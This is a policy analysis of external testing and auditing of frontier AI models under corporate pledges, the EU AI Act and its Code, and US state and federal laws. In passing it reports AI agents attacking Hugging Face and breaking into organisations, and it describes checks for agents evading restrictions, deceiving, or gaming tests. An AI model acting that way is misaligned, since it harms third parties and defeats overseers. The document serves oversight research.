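- a direct line to the board and other governing bodies
- freedom to publish, and protection from retaliation
- evaluators with different specialities and points of view at each company

The forum's members would probably do much of this work, so they have an interest in the terms, but any evaluator would need them to report bad news about the company it is testing. Protection from retaliation may be the hardest term to secure by contract, since a company can most easily punish an evaluator by not inviting it back.

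Anthropic announced its first embedded evaluator on the same day. It chose Faculty, an AI specialist owned by the consulting firm Accenture, to test models and their safeguards and to assess alignment. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work. Anthropic admitted that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for paying them.

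That is a lot of money for a field in which the first case was one person's three-week visit. Accenture is also an odd choice for an independent check, because it helps businesses and governments adopt AI and is now Anthropic's partner in a joint investment. In October Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture is probably too large to depend on Anthropic, but the unit doing the evaluating may not be. Anthropic also works with SecureBio and METR, and is in early talks with Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked.

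OpenAI has been slower to name an embedded evaluator, but plans to let outside groups test its models during training, as Stan reports.

Charnock and colleagues give the most detailed proposal so far for how such visits should work. They would start with three subjects that an outsider can't judge through an API. The first is whether the company's monitoring covers what its internal agents do, and whether anyone follows up on the alarms. The second is whether those agents can get around the restrictions on them. The third is whether the models show signs of deception or of gaming their tests at any stage of development, and whether the company's methods for preventing this will still work on more capable models.

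Evaluators would have the same access as senior alignment researchers or staff who do similar risk assessments. If the company refused a request for more access, it would have to explain why. The assessment would run continuously because models and safeguards change often. A serious incident would trigger a separate investigation. The evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company would have only a narrow right to redact sensitive information, and the evaluators would tell readers whether the redactions affected the conclusions.

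One named senior employee would be accountable for the company's response. If a serious problem remained, the evaluators would take it to the board or a similar body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the practice matured, they could go to a government agency as a last resort.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR meets some of these conditions. METR had deep access and could tell readers that the redactions mattered. But for the November study, Anthropic had a very broad right to redact, covering any non-public information.

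The investigation at OpenAI fell short in other ways. The visitors couldn't query the model that led the attack or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data, and they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Charnock and colleagues reasonably attribute some of these problems to the visit's limited purpose. The problems also suggest that access like an employee's is of limited use to a very small team with six days.

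Employee-like access doesn't guarantee a good test either. Evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat, Hugging Face's head of policy, Irene Solaiman, said, according to EconoTimes. Repeatability is a weakness of embedded work, because nobody else can rerun METR's analysis at Anthropic.

Charnock and colleagues defend the idea by pointing to nuclear plants, banks and meat processors, where on-site inspection is routine. The comparison is good evidence that a company can let outsiders in without losing its secrets. But Gyges's objection about bank supervisors also applies to nuclear plants and meat processors, because American law gives inspectors the right to enter all three.

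### A standards body run by the industry

Voluntary testing could depend less on individual companies if a common body ran it. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed this in July 2026, using as his model the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes rules for American stockbrokers and can fine or expel them. By September, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before deployment, according to a CNN report recounted in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). The talks had begun before that month's alarm over AI safety.

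Under Hassabis's plan, the industry would pay for the review body and the federal government would oversee it, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Developers would submit models for review voluntarily at first, but passing could later become a condition of selling a model.

A shared body could apply the same tests to every developer, and a company unhappy with its results couldn't shop around for a friendlier evaluator. But FINRA has power over American brokerages because the law requires nearly all of those that deal with the public to belong, even if they dislike its decisions. Membership in Hassabis's body would be voluntary, at least in the early years, and the developer with the most worrying model would have the most reason to leave.

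Hassabis's rivals liked the proposal but had their own preferences. Amodei wants something closer to the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power to block a release from the first day. Altman prefers an international forum led by the United States, on the model of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which would certify countries and companies and use access to models and markets to make them comply. None of the three defends purely voluntary testing as the long-term arrangement. Axios also reports suspicion about their agreement, because the biggest companies already have the lawyers and security teams to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers don't.

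Musk also proposed that the leading American developers and three or four Chinese ones test each other's models before release. Rivals have no wish to flatter each other, but they have a motive to exaggerate faults and would welcome an early look at a competitor's work.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Bogen wants agreed measurements, ways to tell the people affected about failed checks, and a duty to fix what the testers find. A voluntary body could supply the measurements, but it would probably struggle to enforce a duty to fix problems because members could resign.

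### The White House's secret framework

The federal government's scheme for reviewing models started out stricter. President Trump was due to sign an executive order on advanced AI on 21 May 2026, but dropped it a few hours beforehand. David Sacks, his former AI czar, had reportedly raised concerns, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Trump said he didn't want to "get in the way of" America's lead in AI (binarybreakaway, *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, 2026). He signed a new version on 2 June.

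Accounts differ on how much the order changed before Trump signed it in June. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* describes a mandatory 90-day review that became a voluntary 30-day one, and a formal power to evaluate models that was replaced by "collaboration". BGR also calls the June order a scaled-back version. But Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the May draft "nearly identical". The mandatory review may already have been dropped by the time Trump refused to sign, but this is a guess.

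In the final order, Trump disclaimed any authority to require a licence or advance clearance for an AI model, as the law firm Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* explains. The Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. They would use it to decide which models count as "covered frontier models", according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*. Developers of those models could then choose to give the government access for 30 days before deployment.

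Officials finished the framework by their deadline of 1 August and then told a handful of technology companies that they would not publish it. Semafor reported that some in the industry were concerned that companies may not volunteer for a review they haven't been told about. Because the benchmark is classified, developers who weren't briefed also can't work out for themselves whether their models are covered. Officials generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the briefings, according to The Next Web.

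In September more than 25 organisations, from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked the White House to publish the text of the framework. They argued that secrecy would entrench the largest companies and leave everyone else uninformed. The administration has not publicly argued for secrecy, but The Next Web gives a reason for it: adversaries could learn from a published framework what the government checks and what it doesn't. That is a good reason to keep the test questions secret, but not to hide who carries out the review, how long it takes and what happens to a company that refuses.

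The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act, then sued. In September it narrowed its request to a few kinds of record, including the framework's text, the names of the government's "trusted partners" and the legal authority for the scheme. Bot Mutiny reports that on 30 October the government said it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none. One was a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, which the government withheld under exemptions for classified material, information protected by other laws, and internal deliberations. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* presents the refusal as a retreat from an agreement the government made with Protect Democracy in September.

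The scheme may also not be truly voluntary, because developers may not feel free to decline. The government had already stepped in twice that summer to restrict or delay access to new models, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Axios reports. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration was building a "de facto licensing regime" behind closed doors. If Thierer is right, companies face the pressure of a mandate without the published rules or right of appeal that normally come with one. The public also hasn't seen the framework or any results from it, so outsiders can't tell whether it has made any model safer.

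The White House has been more open about a second voluntary arrangement. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a one-page accord that Trump called "morally binding". They promised "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). Sacks praised the companies for accepting responsibility, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

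The accord had no deadlines until early December, when the six companies agreed on some with the administration. By 31 December 2026, each is to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the pledges remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by hiring an auditor who had not yet started work.

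## What does European law require?

Unlike the White House's voluntary schemes, the EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate their most capable models, but it lets them do the evaluations themselves. The commitment to use external evaluators comes from the Code of Practice, which is voluntary.

### The Act, the recital and the Code

Under Article 55 of the Act, the developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, including adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave. The developer must also assess and reduce the risks to the EU as a whole, report serious incidents, and protect the model from hacking and theft. The full text of *Article 55*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, does not mention outside evaluators.

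The EU AI Act mentions independent external testing only in Recital 114. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the front of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret the articles, but they create no duties. Recital 114 describes developers testing their models "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". On the most natural reading, a developer may use either its own staff or outsiders. The recital does not specify who decides when internal testing is not enough.

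The Code of Practice fills in much of what Article 55 leaves vague. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. The safety and security chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, commits developers that sign it to using outside evaluators. Following the Code is not conclusive evidence that a signatory complies with the Act.

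Developers may rely on the Code to show compliance only until the EU publishes a harmonised standard, a technical standard written at the Commission's request. A developer that meets the standard is legally presumed to have met its obligations. The standard's writers will therefore have another chance to decide whether outside testing is necessary.

### Testing before release

Appendix 3.5 of the safety chapter sets the default. Besides testing a model itself, a signatory ensures that qualified independent evaluators test it too. This applies to each systemic risk the signatory has identified, and every signatory has to consider at least four:

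- attacks or accidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials
- humans losing control of a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- large-scale manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour

METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would have covered only part of this list. A developer releasing a much more capable model would probably need several evaluators with different specialities.

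A signatory completes the outside tests as part of a full risk assessment before putting the model on the market. It repeats the assessment when something seriously weakens its case that the risks are acceptable, and normally every six months for its most capable models. It can reuse any parts that are still valid. Lighter checks during development don't require outside testers, so this timetable generally doesn't cover a model that a developer is still using only internally, such as the unreleased model that did most of the damage in the attack on Hugging Face.

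A signatory does not need outside evaluators if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a model already accepted as safe. It also does not need them if it has looked for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any, provided it started looking early and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. The Code's example of a suitable search is a public call open for 20 business days.

A signatory that fails to find outside evaluators can still release its model, but it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. If it takes this seriously, it should reject a result that would have been barely good enough with outside confirmation. But the Code doesn't quantify the adjustment, so a developer in a hurry could treat it as a formality. The main safeguard is that the developer must justify the lack of outside evaluators in its report to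 the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

An evaluator might turn the work down because the contract is too restrictive. Appendix 3.5 sets out what a developer owes the evaluators it uses, but not what it must offer those it is trying to recruit. The AI Office could decide that a search conducted on such restrictive terms wasn't genuine, but it would first have to learn what the developer had offered.

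An evaluator must have expertise in the particular risk, experience of testing models and proper information security, and must agree to protect any commercial secrets it needs to see. Appendix 3.4 gives examples of suitable backgrounds for people who test models, including a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field. Having its own experts does not exempt a developer from using outside evaluators. For cybersecurity, however, Appendix 4.5 calls for outside reviews only where the developer's expertise is inadequate.

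Samwald and colleagues define an "independent external" evaluator strictly, as one that has no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory and reaches its conclusions free of the signatory's control. The definition doesn't forbid payment, so a commercial evaluator with many clients could qualify, but one that earned most of its income from a single developer presumably couldn't.

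### What the developer owes its evaluators

Under Appendix 3.4, evaluators should get enough access to test the model properly. Where appropriate, this includes the model's reasoning, its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer) and the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version. They should also get relevant information, such as details of the training data and earlier test results. The developer must provide enough computing power and engineering support for them to find bugs and rerun tests. It may not store or analyse their prompts or the model's responses without their permission, because a developer that sees the questions could train the model to answer them.

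The weak point is that much of this depends on the word "appropriate". In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out that the Code does not specify what appropriate access means in practice. A developer could offer only an API and argue, sometimes correctly, that the test in question did not require access to activations.

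The Code is more exact about time, describing at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and testing methods. METR had about half that time to test Claude Mythos 5.1, and no more for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The two developers may have met the Code through other evaluators or relied on an exception. But if those tests are typical, evaluators get much less time than the Code describes as appropriate.

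A developer that starts with a public call and then allows 20 business days for testing needs about eight weeks, not counting time to act on the results. It could halve that by keeping evaluators on standing contracts, although a standing contract may make an evaluator more reluctant to upset its client.

The developer attaches the evaluators' reports to its own report to the AI Office, as far as confidentiality allows. It explains why it chose the evaluators and whether and how their input affected its decision to go ahead. It must also describe the access and resources it gave them, or have them tell the AI Office directly. An official can therefore see whether a developer gave its evaluators too little access or ignored their warnings.

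The public gets much less, because a developer publishes a summary of its own report only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it may remove sensitive commercial information from that summary. Appendix 3.5 does not give evaluators a veto over the release.

### Access after release

Once a model is on the market, Measure 3.5 of the Code separately requires the signatory to give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version it has released, to that version's reasoning, and to a corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. The exception for similarly safe models also applies here. The signatory can provide access through an API, on its own premises or hardware, or by letting people download the weights.

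The developer publishes the criteria for choosing among applicants, so researchers it would not have thought to invite can apply. This helps catch problems that nobody looked for before release. It could also give academics more than the public product to study. But the developer still writes the criteria and decides how many evaluators are enough.

The Code protects these evaluators much better than the ones who test before release. The developer promises not to take legal or technical retaliation against them for testing the model or publishing what they find, which should rule out suing them or closing their accounts. In return, they must not:

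- deliberately disrupt the service without permission
- deliberately misuse confidential user data
- use their access for activities that seriously endanger public safety
- use their findings to threaten anyone

They also have to follow the developer's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. Under that procedure, the developer can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings. It can do so for longer only in exceptional cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

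This exception may cover some of the most important findings. An evaluator who discovers a reliable way to bypass a model's biological safeguards shouldn't publish it until the developer has fixed them, and the fix may take more than six weeks. Even so, a deadline with an exception is better than the open-ended approval rights in METR's contracts.

Appendix 3.5 does not include the 30-day limit, so an evaluator that tests a model before release has to rely on its contract and on the general requirement that the developer not control its conclusions. A developer could probably let the evaluator reach its own conclusions and still prevent it from making them public for a long time.

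### How the duty changed during drafting

The experts produced three drafts before the final Code. Under the first, from November 2024, signatories would "ensure sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", according to The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*. The draft named the AI Office as one possible tester, alongside outside evaluators, who might also review evidence the developer had collected. It did not specify how much testing was sufficient. The Decoder noted at the time that the Act did not provide for such audits.

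The second draft, from December 2024, kept outside assessment and attached performance indicators to the commitments. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, dropped those indicators and had 16 commitments for developers of models with systemic risk. One commitment, specifically on outside assessors, would have required signatories to obtain independent assessments of systemic risk, including tests of the model, before release unless the model qualified as sufficiently safe. After release, signatories would have had to help outsiders do more exploratory work.

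The final safety chapter has only ten commitments, and none is about outside assessors. The duty before release moved to an appendix on how to test models, and the duty after release moved to the measure on monitoring. More importantly, the outsiders' role changed. The March draft would have had them assess the risk, which could include judging the developer's argument that a model was safe, whereas the final Code requires them to test the model. A developer can meet Appendix 3.5 without showing any outsider how it reasoned from the test results to a decision to release.

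That is a loss, because METR's criticisms of Anthropic's risk reports were largely about such reasoning. But the final text is far more precise than the first draft about what evaluators need. A developer can dispute whether testing was "sufficient" more easily than whether it lasted 20 days.

Technology companies and their trade associations objected to outside assessment throughout. They argued that lawmakers had considered making it compulsory while negotiating the Act and had rejected the idea, so the Code's drafters should not reintroduce it. The Act's history partly supports this argument. The version that the European Parliament adopted in 2023 listed model evaluation involving independent experts among the methods developers should use. The final Act mentions independent testing only in a recital, as an alternative to internal testing.

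Supporters of outside testing can reply that the Code is voluntary, so it can't impose what the lawmakers refused to impose. They can also point out that Recital 114 expressly allows for outside testing where appropriate, and that a code of practice is meant to work out details such as when that is. Finally, Article 55 requires evaluation that reflects the state of the art, and several leading developers were already inviting outsiders to test their models in 2024.

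The companies are right about the Act, but their objection to the Code is weaker. Although the Act does not require external evaluation in every case, it does not prevent a voluntary code from recommending it. The objection would be stronger if the Commission treated developers that refused to sign as though the Code were binding on them.

### Who signed, and what the others must show

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it accepted outside evaluation but must show in some other way that it complies with the transparency and copyright rules.

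Most American developers of leading models have signed, but Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not. None of the major Chinese developers has signed. Many of the smaller signatories have probably never made a model with systemic risk, so their signatures add little outside testing.

Developers that do not sign the Code must still comply with Article 55 and show the European Commission "alternative adequate means" of doing so. Its *General FAQ* explains that they should report the measures they have taken and could, for instance, compare them with the Code's measures in a gap analysis. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models, because the AI Office will know less about what they are doing.

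If Meta put a model with systemic risk on the European market without outside tests, a gap analysis would reveal the omission. Meta could answer that its internal tests were equally good and that Recital 114 permits them. The Act would not automatically rule out that answer, but Meta would have to defend it, while a signatory that had followed Appendix 3.5 could cite its use of outside evaluators.

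The Code is voluntary in law but puts some pressure on developers that don't sign. The pressure seems fair as long as the Commission is willing to accept a good alternative. If it rejected every alternative that didn't involve outsiders, it would turn the Code into the mandate that industry says lawmakers refused to pass.

A company that signs the Code may withdraw at any time. A signatory that skips an outside test breaches the Code but does not automatically infringe the Act. The Commission could fine the company only if it found an infringement of the Act itself, such as an inadequate evaluation of the model under Article 55.

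### What the Commission can enforce

The duties on general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, request access to a model, require a developer to reduce risks, and restrict or recall a model. *Article 101* also lets it fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. When setting the amount, the Commission takes account of commitments the developer has made under the Code.

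Article 92 of the AI Act also lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a model when the information it has gathered is not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or when it wants to investigate systemic risk. The office must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation, and a developer that refuses them access risks a fine.

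In July 2026 the European Commission adopted detailed rules for these tests, and they entered into force on 10 August. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission request access to a model's weights, its source code and the infrastructure it runs on, including every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission must specify the access it needs, which has to suit the purpose of the evaluation. It can also require the developer to turn off logging so that the company can't watch what the evaluators try.

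This is the access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embedded evaluators two months later, except that the Commission doesn't need the companies' consent. This power also answers the objection that embedded evaluators lack the legal powers of a bank supervisor. But the Commission may choose never to use it, and Article 92 doesn't require the Commission to test every new model or publish its findings.

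Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the expert has had with the developer or another developer over at least the previous 12 months. Such a contract doesn't automatically disqualify the expert. If it did, the Commission would struggle to appoint the people who know these models best, because most of them gained their experience working with developers.

The regulation also lets the Commission temporarily keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent infringement. As a rule, though, a developer does not need the Commission's permission to release a model.

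### What it has done so far

The European Commission prefers to begin with technical discussions with developers and to use its formal powers only if those are not enough, as it explains in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, as Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

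The Commission's language hardened after the summer's hacking incidents. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it could restrict, withdraw "or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, disclosed that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. She said they covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report. The AI Office had found that the documents the two companies volunteered were insufficient. It is therefore checking on external evaluation, but it hasn't published its questions or the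 answers.

The Commission could open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or delay them until January, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that it was still assessing the companies' replies. By 6 December 2026, the Commission had not announced a fine or a recall under these rules.

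The cases may depend on whether the Act covers internal research, which its text leaves unclear. The Act exempts research, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations during tests. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but lawyers dispute that the Act extends that far (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*).

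The Code is clearer on this point. Its signatories, which include OpenAI and Anthropic, recognise that they should assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. But if the lawyers are right, the Commission may be unable to fine them for breaking that part of the Code, and even a company that followed it perfectly would not have needed outside evaluators until it was ready to release the model.

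## What do American laws and bills require?

American law is clearer than the EU's about models that a developer uses only internally, but it requires less outside evaluation. No federal law requires developers to let anyone test their models, and the White House's testing framework is voluntary. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require an outside check. Auditors will examine whether a developer complies with the Illinois law, which they can do without testing a model. A bill in Congress would go further, and a draft that Anthropic has circulated there would also go further in some ways.

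Politicians and lawyers use "audit", "assessment" and "verification" for all of these measures, which hides how much the measures differ. DLA Piper (2026), for instance, says Illinois requires third-party audits "of artificial intelligence (AI) models". The table compares the main measures, all of which apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

| Measure | Who is covered | What outsiders must assess | Who assesses | When | What the public sees | Power to stop a release |
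|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act (laws) | Frontier developers, with more duties for large ones | Nothing | Nobody | Never | The developer's safety framework and transparency reports | No approval needed |
| Illinois SB 315 (law) | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Compliance with the law's rules on frameworks and reporting | A third party the developer hires | Every year from 2028 | A summary and a redacted report | No approval needed; fines of up to $3 million per violation |
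| FRONTIER Act, compliance audit (bill) | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Compliance with the developer's own safety framework | A third party the developer hires | Every year, starting within a year of enactment | A summary and a redacted report | The Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| FRONTIER Act, assessment (bill) | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Whether the framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are good enough | A federally licensed organisation the developer hires | Reports at least every six months | A summary and a redacted report | As above |

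### California and New York

California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025. According to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*, it mainly requires the biggest AI companies to disclose their safety and security protocols and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act is similar in scope and substance, according to DLA Piper.

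Neither law requires an outside audit or test. Advocates wanted audits in both, but the legislatures dropped them, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. In California, a large developer has to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and its report on a new model has to state how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used none can say so and release the model. The only pressure to use them is that a company may be embarrassed if all its rivals do.

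New York's proposals for third-party verifiers would bring the state closer to Illinois, while California's SB 813 regulates the assessors instead.

### Who Illinois covers, and from when

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026. The act applies to anyone who trains a model above the compute threshold, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Only "large frontier developers" need an auditor, meaning companies that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A well-funded laboratory with a frontier model but little revenue would not need an audit, however dangerous its model was.

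The Act is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
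- escaped the control of its developer or user

This is narrower than the list in the EU's Code of Practice. It leaves out large-scale manipulation and cyberattacks in which human hackers stay in charge and use the model as a tool.

Published summaries disagree about when the duties begin. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) mentions only the disclosure and whistleblower rules as starting in 2027. Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reported that lawmakers had moved the effective date to 2028. The law firm Wilson Sonsini has it right: most of the Act applies from 1 January 2027, and only the safety framework and the audit wait until 1 January 2028. So from the start of 2027 a frontier developer must:

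- publish a transparency report with each new model
- report critical safety incidents, normally within 72 hours
- make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk
- let employees who assess or manage safety incidents report dangers without retaliation

A large developer must also file a disclosure statement listing its owners and contact details. Every three months, it must normally send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

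A large developer's transparency report is supposed to summarise the risk assessments it made under its framework, but Illinois doesn't require a framework until 2028, so a developer without one would have little to summarise in 2027. This shouldn't matter much in practice, because California already requires large developers to have a framework.

From 1 January 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying as large, a developer must retain an auditor every year. The Act doesn't set a deadline for the auditor to finish, so the audit could arrive later than the start date suggests. The developer must publish the report within 30 days of its completion.

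### What the auditor checks

The auditor checks compliance with Section 10 of the Act, which covers frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and false statements. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, including how the developer decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it applies, how it protects unreleased weights from theft, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally.

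The auditor's report states whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and recommends improvements. It must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible for the framework have the authority to carry it out. This could be the most valuable part of the audit, because interviews and minutes might show that the person in charge of safety has no power to delay a launch, which a test of a model can't show.

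The developer has to give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of anything it has published under the Act. The developer may forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. It can pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. Late amendments dealt with auditors' qualifications, the contents of the audit and the protection of proprietary information. Rewind 93.5 attributes them to concerns from Senate Republicans, the state's emergency agency and Anthropic, among others.

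The public gets a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The developer makes the redactions and must describe and justify them as far as secrecy permits. The state's Attorney General and emergency agency are also entitled only to a redacted copy, so an official who suspects that the developer has cut something important would need another legal route to the full text.

### How to pass without an outside test

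Suppose a developer writes in its framework that it will seek outside evaluation "as appropriate", the phrase that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have used. It trains a new model, tests it internally and decides that outside evaluation isn't appropriate this time. It then states in its transparency report that no outsiders took part.

A developer can pass the audit even if nobody outside the company has prompted the model. The auditor would find that the framework describes an approach to using third parties and that the transparency report states how far they were involved, as the Act requires. The auditor would also find that the developer followed its own procedure and that the right executive signed off.

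If the framework had promised an outside test of every new model, skipping one would break the law, and the Attorney General could seek a fine of up to $1 million for a first violation. The Act usefully gives legal force to firm promises, but this also gives developers a reason not to make them. A developer that weakens an existing promise must publish its justification within 30 days, which may deter some from doing so.

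An Illinois auditor could choose to test a model. A good one might rerun some of the developer's own tests to check whether the published results are true, since the audit covers the rule against false statements. But the Act doesn't mention access to the model, let alone to a helpful-only version. If the developer refused access, the auditor would have to argue that the test was reasonably necessary for judging compliance, and the developer could hire a less demanding auditor the next year.

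The audit could still be useful. For example, an auditor who read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report could ask whether the public version played down how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

### The FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with two co-sponsors from each party. The House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

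The federal bill has three tiers. Anyone who trains a frontier model must publish a transparency report when deploying it and report critical safety incidents. A large developer must also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year. The audit provision closely follows the wording of the Illinois Act, but the auditor checks compliance only with the developer's framework and has a right to see staff and systems as well as documents. The financial test also differs, so a company that spends heavily on AI but earns little could fall under the federal bill and escape the Illinois audit.

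The third tier would require "very large" developers, probably only a handful of companies, to hire an independent verification organisation with a federal licence. The verifier would judge whether a developer's framework and everything built on it are good enough. The compliance audit only checks whether the developer follows its framework, so a company that follows a weak one would pass the audit but should fail the verifier's assessment.

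A developer's safeguards are legally "good enough" if they ensure that the model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the probability and size of each. This is very hard to calculate because nobody has a reliable estimate of the chance that a given model will help someone kill thousands of people, and a company can always project enormous benefits. Two competent verifiers could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same test results.

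The assessment runs on a fixed timetable:

1. The verifier sends its report to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and to the developer at the same time, at least every six months.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the verifier what it will do about the recommendations.
3. Within another seven days, the verifier gives its opinion on whether that is adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the government its response, including the verifier's opinion, and publishes a redacted version of the report.

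The report goes to the developer and the government at the same time, so the developer has no chance to negotiate the findings before the government reads them. METR's contracts have given companies such a chance. The government can also see the unredacted report on request, which Illinois officials can't.

If new information overturns an earlier favourable finding, the verifier has seven days to report it. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a critical safety incident. The bill counts loss of control of a model as such an incident even if nobody is hurt, whereas Illinois counts it only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face would therefore probably have qualified under the bill.

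Even this bill doesn't expressly require the verifier to test a model. To get a licence, a verifier has to submit a plan setting out its benchmarks and methods. The Under Secretary has to issue regulations setting minimum requirements for assessments, and these could make testing compulsory or leave it to the verifier. A verifier can lose its licence if models it approved prove inadequately safeguarded, which gives it a good reason to test them. But the bill also protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct.

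The assessment also does not have to happen before a release. A developer could receive a favourable report in January and release a much stronger model in February, with the next regular report not due until July. The verifier should issue a supplementary report if the new model undermines its earlier conclusion, but by then the model may already be in use. The European Code, by contrast, calls for outside testing before release, though with exceptions.

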